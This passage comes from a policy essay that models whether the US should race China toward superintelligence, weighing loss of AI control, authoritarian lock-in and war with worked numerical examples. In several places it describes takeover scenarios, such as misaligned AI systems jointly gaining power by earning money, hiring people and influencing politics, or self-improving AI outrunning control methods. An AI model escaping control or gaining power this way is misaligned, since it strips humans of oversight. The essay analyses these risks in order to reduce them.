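The argument about war is that a rival facing permanent defeat has a strong motive to attack first. The argument about loss of control is that an AI able to defeat the armies of great powers could also defeat the country that built it, so losing control of it would be as severe as possible. Loss of control would also be more likely. To be decisive, a system must be far ahead of every other army and AI, including any coalition of them. Slow progress would rarely produce such a gap, because rivals would copy the techniques or intervene once they saw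 how the race was going. A decisive advantage therefore suggests very rapid improvement, perhaps through AI that improves itself. Methods that control today's systems might fail on much stronger ones, and there would be little time to invent new methods.

The shared premise has a simple effect on the comparison. Call the probability that AI will be decisive d. If it is, racing prevents an amount of expected harm G and adds an amount C. Suppose for now that if AI is not decisive, racing does neither. Then:

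Net benefit of racing = d × G − d × C = d × (G − C)

Racing is worthwhile if its benefit, G, is larger than its harm, C. The probability that AI will be decisive, d, does not affect which is larger, because halving d halves both the expected benefit and the expected harm. Someone who doubts that AI will be decisive should therefore consider the whole question less important, but should not change sides.

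Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. China building it would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination, which the United States considers equally bad. A state that cares above all about its own survival would build it, since 10% is less than 20%. If there is only a 50% chance that superintelligence would be decisive, and both dangers depend on that, the figures become 5% and 10%, and the state still builds it.

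So the shared premise makes racing dangerous but doesn't prove that it is a mistake. The result in the example depends on the 20% chance that China goes ahead if the United States does not. If an agreement brought that chance below 10%, holding back would be better. Katzke and Futerman put so much weight on verification because it can lower that chance even if nobody has settled how powerful superintelligence would be.

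In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace, who led the 2023 survey, argues that AI is not clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish country. People find this hard to accept when companies say they are racing and behave as if they are. She compares it to watching chess champions play aggressively and being told it is not a tournament. The companies' behaviour shows what they believe, but not whether there is a prize worth the risk.

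In general, only a premise that one side needs more than the other can change the verdict.

| Premise | Does the benefit of racing need it? | Do the harms need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Very powerful AI arrives | Yes | Yes |
| AI gives its first owner a decisive advantage | Mostly | Partly |
| Racing changes who wins | Yes | No |
| The winning country stays democratic | Yes | No |
| Haste displaces safety work that would have mattered | No | Yes, for loss of control |
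| A rival expects an attack to succeed | No | Yes, for war |

Evidence that the United States would stay ahead without racing weakens the case for racing, because it reduces the expected benefit but not the harms. The case is strengthened by evidence that a few extra months of safety work would achieve nothing. Debates about whether superintelligence is possible matter a great deal for how much attention the subject deserves, but they do little to show whether a country should race.

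### Dangers that do not need a decisive advantage

The shared premise does not cancel out completely, because the two sides do not both depend on it fully. Carlsmith puts less weight than many writers on very rapid progress or on one actor coming to dominate the world. In his argument, many misaligned systems could together take power that none could take alone, partly by peaceful means such as earning money, paying people to work for them, and influencing politics. He thinks these methods would work in roughly the same way with one leading system or many.

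He does think people are more likely to recover if progress is gradual. They might see failures of increasing severity, contain them, and respond with recalls, laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer nuclear power stations, and people have held back from human cloning. Gradual progress therefore makes loss of control less likely, but a race weakens this protection too, because a developer that takes on the extra burden of a safe method (the "alignment tax") falls behind those that don't.

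The formula needs another term to allow for this. Let G₀ and C₀ be the harm that racing prevents and adds if AI is not decisive:

Net benefit of racing = d × (G − C) + (1 − d) × (G₀ − C₀)

The better choice can now depend on d, the probability that AI is decisive. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the 10% risk of losing control and the severity of losing it are the same whether or not AI is decisive. If the United States builds superintelligence, the expected harm is 10 points either way. If it holds back and AI is decisive, the expected harm is 20 points, as before. If it holds back and AI is not decisive, a Chinese system could not dominate the world but could still escape control, so the expected harm is 2 points (a 10% risk in the 20% of cases where China builds it). Building is then better only if d is above about 44%. If loss of control is half as likely when AI is not decisive,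 the threshold falls to about 29%.

Someone who doubts that AI will be decisive but still fears that it will escape control therefore has a reason to oppose racing. Fearon's doubts that AI could overcome nuclear weapons count against racing in this way, even though they also make a Chinese victory less frightening.

The risk of war breaks the symmetry for another reason. Racing prevents world domination only if superintelligence would actually be decisive, but a rival such as China may attack because it believes this, rightly or wrongly, even if Americans doubt it. If a race added 3 points of expected harm from war whether or not superintelligence would be decisive, and both other dangers in the example depended on a decisive advantage, building would be better only if d, the probability of such an advantage, were above 30%.

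G₀ may not be zero either. Countries that came to depend on Chinese AI for their industry, communications and policing might gradually lose the ability to refuse Beijing's demands, even if China never had a decisive military advantage. Racing might prevent some of that. But domination that took decades would give other governments time to find new suppliers or build their own systems, and cheap, widely available models would probably help them more than racing to superintelligence.

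## Which probabilities decide the comparison

Nobody has measured how much racing changes the risks of loss of control, authoritarian lock-in or war, so anyone who uses the formula has to guess. We can still use guesses to see which disagreements would change the choice. In the example below, two people could disagree about the risk of war by several percentage points and make the same choice, but a three-point disagreement about the risk of losing control would lead them to opposite choices.

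### A worked example

Suppose lock-in is half as bad as loss of control and a great-power war is a fifth as bad, so S_k is 0.5 and S_w is 0.2. The probabilities in the table are only illustrative.

| | Slowing alone | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of loss of control (m) | 10% | 15% |
| Probability of lock-in if people keep control (k) | 15% | 8% |
| Probability of war (w) | 3% | 5% |
| Harm from loss of control | 0.1000 | 0.1500 |
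| Harm from lock-in | 0.0675 | 0.0340 |
| Harm from war | 0.0060 | 0.0100 |
| Total expected harm | 0.1735 | 0.1940 |

Racing causes about two points more harm than it prevents, where a point is 0.01 on a scale where loss of control is 1. It nearly halves the risk of lock-in, which prevents 3.35 points of harm, but it adds 5 points from loss of control and 0.4 from war.

Each probability has to account for the rival's response. The essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* defines the "race thesis" as the claim that trying to build a decisive AI is America's best bet even if its rivals react against it. The 8% would be too low if it assumed that China would carry on at its old speed.

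### What would make racing the better choice

Changing one number at a time shows how far each would have to move before racing and slowing alone did equal harm:

- Racing wins if it adds less than about 2.9 points to m, which would put m below 12.9%.
- It wins if it cuts k to about 3% instead of 8%.
- It wins if slowing alone would make lock-in about 20% likely instead of 15%.
- It wins if lock-in has a severity weight above about 0.81.

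No change to racing's effect on the risk of war would be enough. Racing's expected harm would be 0.190 if it added no risk of war and 0.184 if it eliminated that risk, both higher than 0.1735.

With these weights, a one-point rise in m does as much harm as a rise of about two and a quarter points in k, or nearly five in w. A race that lowers k by seven points and leaves w unchanged therefore prevents more harm than it causes only if it raises m by less than about three points.

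But supporters of a lead don't accept that racing raises m. If being ahead gave developers enough time to bring m down to 8%, and k and w stayed the same, racing would cause 0.127 of harm, clearly less than not racing. Whether racing raises or lowers m therefore matters more than any other disagreement about these inputs.

That in turn depends on what the winner does with its lead. Suppose m is 8% if the winner uses its lead for safety work and 15% if it doesn't. Racing then beats slowing down alone if the winner is more than about 31% likely to use its lead that way. Even someone quite cynical about governments could believe it is that likely, though the 8% assumes that racing did no lasting damage to safety work.

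### Chip controls with part of the lead spent on safety

A country that holds its rival back and uses part of its lead for safety might face an m of 9%, a k of 11% and a w of 4%. Its expected harm would be 0.148, lower than if it slowed alone or raced.

The 9% is lower than the figure for slowing alone because the more careful country is still likely to finish first. This estimate assumes that companies use the time well. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that companies could use spare computing power to earn revenue from existing models or to do safety research. If they used it only for revenue, m might hardly fall.

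The 11% allows for a smaller lead than a sprint would give. It would probably be lower if, as *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues, safety measures affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The 4% allows for the danger that China would fight before it fell too far behind. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act.

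Chip controls are much harder for racing to beat than slowing alone is.

| What would have to be true for racing to win | Against slowing alone | Against chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control under racing (15%) | Below 12.9% | Below 10.2% |
| Lock-in under racing (8%) | Below 3.2% | Not even 0% is enough |
| Severity weight of lock-in (0.5) | Above 0.81 | Above 1.93 |
| Chance that the winner spends its lead on safety | Above 31% | Above 68% |

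Someone who favors racing only to prevent lock-in would have to think permanent authoritarian rule nearly twice as bad as losing control of AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the same point without numbers, arguing that the main benefit of racing, stopping an adversary from gaining a decisive advantage, is equally a reason to choose the alternatives. Many arguments for racing compare it only with stopping while China continues, the easiest alternative to beat.

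### How likely an agreement must be to hold

Suppose a verified agreement leads to harm of 0.111 if both sides keep it (for instance, with m = 6%, k = 10% and w = 2%) and 0.20 if it breaks down. The agreement is then better than chip controls only if the probability that it holds is above about 58%. To be better than slowing alone, it must hold with a probability above about 30%, and to be better than racing, above about 7%.

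Someone who thinks an agreement would probably fail could therefore still prefer it to a race, but should prefer chip controls to both. The threshold also depends on how much harm a collapse would lead to. If that were 0.25 instead of 0.20, the agreement would have to be about 73% likely to hold.

Neither country currently trusts the other enough for 58% to look realistic. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint warning accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry.

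Amodei offers a way to lower the threshold. According to Kumari, he thinks an agreement needs either strong verification or a scope so limited that cheating would not give either side an overwhelming military advantage. He lists several levels of cooperation, from a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI through tests for acute risks and a global standards body to limits on recursive self-improvement. A limited agreement might result in harm of 0.135 if both sides keep it and 0.155 if it fails. It would need only a 35% chance of holding to beat chip controls, but it could reduce harm by at most 1.3 points more than they would, compared with 3.7 for the broader agreement.

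### The same calculation with published estimates

Published forecasts can replace some of the invented numbers. The next table uses Caplan's 5% for lock-in and several estimates from earlier sections for the risk of losing control. It keeps the example's severity weights and risks of war. It also assumes that racing changes the other two risks in the same proportions as in the example, raising the risk of losing control (m) by half and cutting the risk of lock-in (k) from 5% to about 2.7%.

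| Estimate of m without a race | Slowing alone | Racing | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 0.035 | 0.029 | Racing |
| Specialists in AI risk, 3% | 0.060 | 0.068 | Slowing alone |
| Median in the 2023 survey, 10% | 0.129 | 0.171 | Slowing alone |
| Average in the 2023 survey, 19% | 0.216 | 0.305 | Slowing alone |

Racing is the best option only if m without racing is below about 1.5%. The superforecasters' figure is well below that, but it covers only extinction, and it no longer supports racing either if loss of control is more than four times as likely. War matters much more in this row than in the original example because the other two risks are so small. If a war were about half as bad as loss of control, instead of a fifth as bad, slowing alone would be the best option.

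If we treated these figures as the risk with a race and cut them by a third for slowing alone, the totals would change but all four verdicts would stay the same.

The comparison also depends on Caplan's estimate. If k is 15% without a race and 8% with one, as in the original example, racing prevents more harm than it causes whenever m without a race is below about 6%. The specialists' estimates of m would then favour racing, while the median researcher's estimate in the 2023 survey still would not. The experts disagree enough about m that their estimates could support either policy, even if everyone agrees about everything else.

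A LessWrong post from July 2024, *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, is a rare attempt to do the whole calculation. It assigns a value of 0 to extinction and a value of 1 to a future in which a multinational consortium builds transformative AI. Its results come from a simulation, but the averages are enough to follow the reasoning.

| Who builds it first | Chance of catastrophe | Value without a catastrophe | Expected value |
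|---|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, without a race | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Multinational consortium | 2% | 1 | 0.98 |

On these figures, racing beats leaving the field to China if the United States has more than about a 38% chance of winning. The author finds that racing is the better of the two. The United States could instead try to persuade China to join the consortium, at the risk of failing and letting China build AI first. Persuasion beats racing if it has a 20% chance of success but not a 10% chance, and the threshold calculated from the averages is about 12%.

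That threshold is too low because the model draws each country's date separately from a wide range. Although the author assumes that China is one year behind, the United States wins only about 53% of the time. One commenter suggested starting from the same date for both countries and then putting China a year behind, give or take a year. The United States would then win about 84% of the time, and persuasion would need about a 38% chance of success.

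The case for racing here depends on the assumption that China's AI would be more dangerous than America's. It hardly depends on fear of Chinese rule, because the author gives the future under China a fairly high value. A race gives an average risk of catastrophe of 14.7%, slightly less than the 15% if China builds AI alone, so racing doesn't raise m. Another commenter objected that the author had assumed the conclusion by treating alignment as mostly a matter of luck, when races are bad because they reward developers who put less effort into alignment. The author replied that the consortium's 2% risk reflects a large benefit from effort. The model leaves out war and the option of holding China back with chip controls.

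### What each side has to believe

**Aschenbrenner's** case for racing holds only if k is high without a race or m falls with a lead. He fears a rival's permanent victory, so he might put k at 50% if the United States slows alone and 10% if it races, and weight lock-in at 0.8. With the other numbers unchanged, those values would favor racing even if it raised m from 10% to 41%. Hendrycks and colleagues were afraid officials would take this gamble. *The Selfish Moratorium* says the gamble rests on a hidden assumption that losing control would harm a country less than it expects to gain from supremacy.

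His case also depends on what chip controls could do by themselves. If controls cut k to 20%, with m at 9% and w at 4%, the highest m he should accept from racing drops from 41% to about 17%. To recommend a sprint on top of controls, he has to believe that a few extra months of lead would be decisive, or that the winner would spend them on safety.

Amodei's position requires a moderate slowdown to lower m substantially and k to stay low as long as democracies are ahead. His September essay, quoted by Bauschard, adds that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, so he thinks a Chinese lead would raise both m and k. Anthropic likewise says the task now is largely to avoid squandering America's advantage, which is easier to believe if controls can preserve that advantage without a sprint.

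With the example's figures for chip controls, another month of slowing is worthwhile as long as it adds no more than about two points to k for each point it takes off m. Amodei's rule of slowing only by the size of the lead amounts to a guess that slowing stops being worthwhile when the lead runs out. In his November essay, Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His position therefore depends on careful developers being able to make m very small, which Mowshowitz doubts.

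**Tegmark's** case depends on American restraint lowering m, not just on m being high. Suppose m is 60% whether or not the United States races, because China would build AGI anyway. Expected harm would then be 0.636 if the United States slowed alone and 0.626 if it raced, so racing would be slightly better. But because lock-in matters only in the 40% of futures where people keep control, restraint would be better if it lowered m by only about one point. Tegmark expects China to race if the United States does, and otherwise to restrain its own companies out of self-interest. If he is right about China, his pessimism about control makes his case very strong.

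Rendall and colleagues' conclusion depends on China staying fairly slow when the United States doesn't race. If k is 8% either way, because China isn't racing and an American sprint would only provoke it, slowing alone gives 0.142 and racing gives 0.194. If the AI race is already under way and an American slowdown would raise k to more than about 20%, racing is better. Their doubt about whether China is racing therefore matters more to their conclusion than their warnings about war, at least with these weights.

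Rendall and colleagues also recommend sharing solutions to the alignment problem with China, because no state gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would lower m under every policy, but most under a race, where m is highest. If it cut every m in the example by a third, slowing alone would give 0.143 and racing 0.146, which are nearly equal. Successful safety research can therefore weaken the case against racing, though it would also make both options much safer.

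People can also oppose racing without worrying about loss of control. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* argues that trying to win would be a major blunder even if American superintelligence were certain to stay contained and in the right hands. With m at zero and the other numbers from the example, racing would have to raise the risk of war from 3% to more than 20% before slowing alone was better. With a severity weight of 0.5 for war, a rise to 10% would be enough. This position holds only if a rival is very likely to attack, which RAND doubts.

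### When averages are enough

Someone who thinks m could equally well be 5% or 25% can use 15% in the formula, because the harm at 15% is halfway between the harm at 5% and at 25% as long as the other inputs stay the same. The same is true of k, w and each severity weight, so uncertainty about an input does not by itself favour any policy.

Averages can mislead if two inputs tend to be high in the same futures, and very powerful AI would raise both m and k. Suppose that, for slowing alone, m is 18% and k is 28% if AI is extremely powerful, both are 2% if it isn't, and the two cases are equally likely. The averages are still 10% and 15%, but the harm from lock-in falls by about half a point because lock-in is most likely in the futures where people are also most likely to lose control. Similar assumptions for racing lower its harm by nearly as much, so the comparison hardly changes.

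Averages also leave out risk aversion, which means giving a small chance of the worst outcome more weight than it gets in an average. Most people are risk-averse when they insure a house, and they can't repeat a gamble on the whole future until their luck evens out. An essay in Lawfare compares the AI race to a footrace between two evenly matched runners who could agree to cancel it. Each should run if the prize is large and the danger of losing is small. But evenly matched runners both have to take losing seriously, and according to the essay, cancelling is the obvious choice.

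A simple way to include risk aversion is to square the severity weights, which leaves loss of control at 1 but lowers lock-in to 0.25 and war to 0.04. Slowing alone then beats racing by 3.4 points instead of 2.1. Risk aversion favors slowing here because loss of control has the highest weight, so an equally risk-averse person who thinks lock-in is worse could prefer to race.

The severity weights for loss of control and lock-in are high mainly because both are irreversible, so adding a further penalty for irreversibility would count it twice. Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution only when people could learn something before they have to commit.

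### When the chance to learn favours waiting

Suppose developers have a new method for controlling powerful AI, and it is equally likely to work or fail. Racing leads to a harm of 0.05 if the method works and 0.25 if it fails, while a slower pace leads to 0.16 either way. A year of testing would show whether the method works, but starting the race a year late adds 0.02 to the harm.

| Policy | Method works | Method fails | Average harm |
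|---|---|---|---|
| Race now | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Keep the slower pace | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Test for a year, and race only if the method works | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.115 |

On average, racing does less harm than a permanently slower pace, but testing first does less than either. Testing keeps the country from racing in the half of cases where that would do great harm. It loses this advantage if a year's delay adds more than 0.09 to the harm of racing, or if the tests are right less than about 65% of the time. Waiting a year without testing would only add the harm of the delay.

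Waiting is valuable only if the country can still choose afterwards. A country that waits a year and keeps its lead can speed up then, but one that has raced can't easily slow down, because its rival has probably sped up too and the two governments will find it harder to cooperate. If China would use that year to gain a decisive advantage, though, the United States couldn't reverse its decision to slow down either.

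This is why Tan finds that the usual advice to wait under uncertainty fails when each side expects the other to act first. An agreement could keep the choice open for longer, though perhaps not indefinitely, since Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

Governments can also prepare to slow down before deciding whether to do so. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They would define in advance the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies reached it, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Any measure taken now should target only serious and irreversible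 harms, and should have small downsides or clear benefits even if the danger turns out to be small.

The United States could develop technology for verifying agreements between governments that don't trust each other. If China never signs an agreement, the United States will have lost only what it spent on development. If China does want one, the two governments won't have to spend another year or two building the equipment first.
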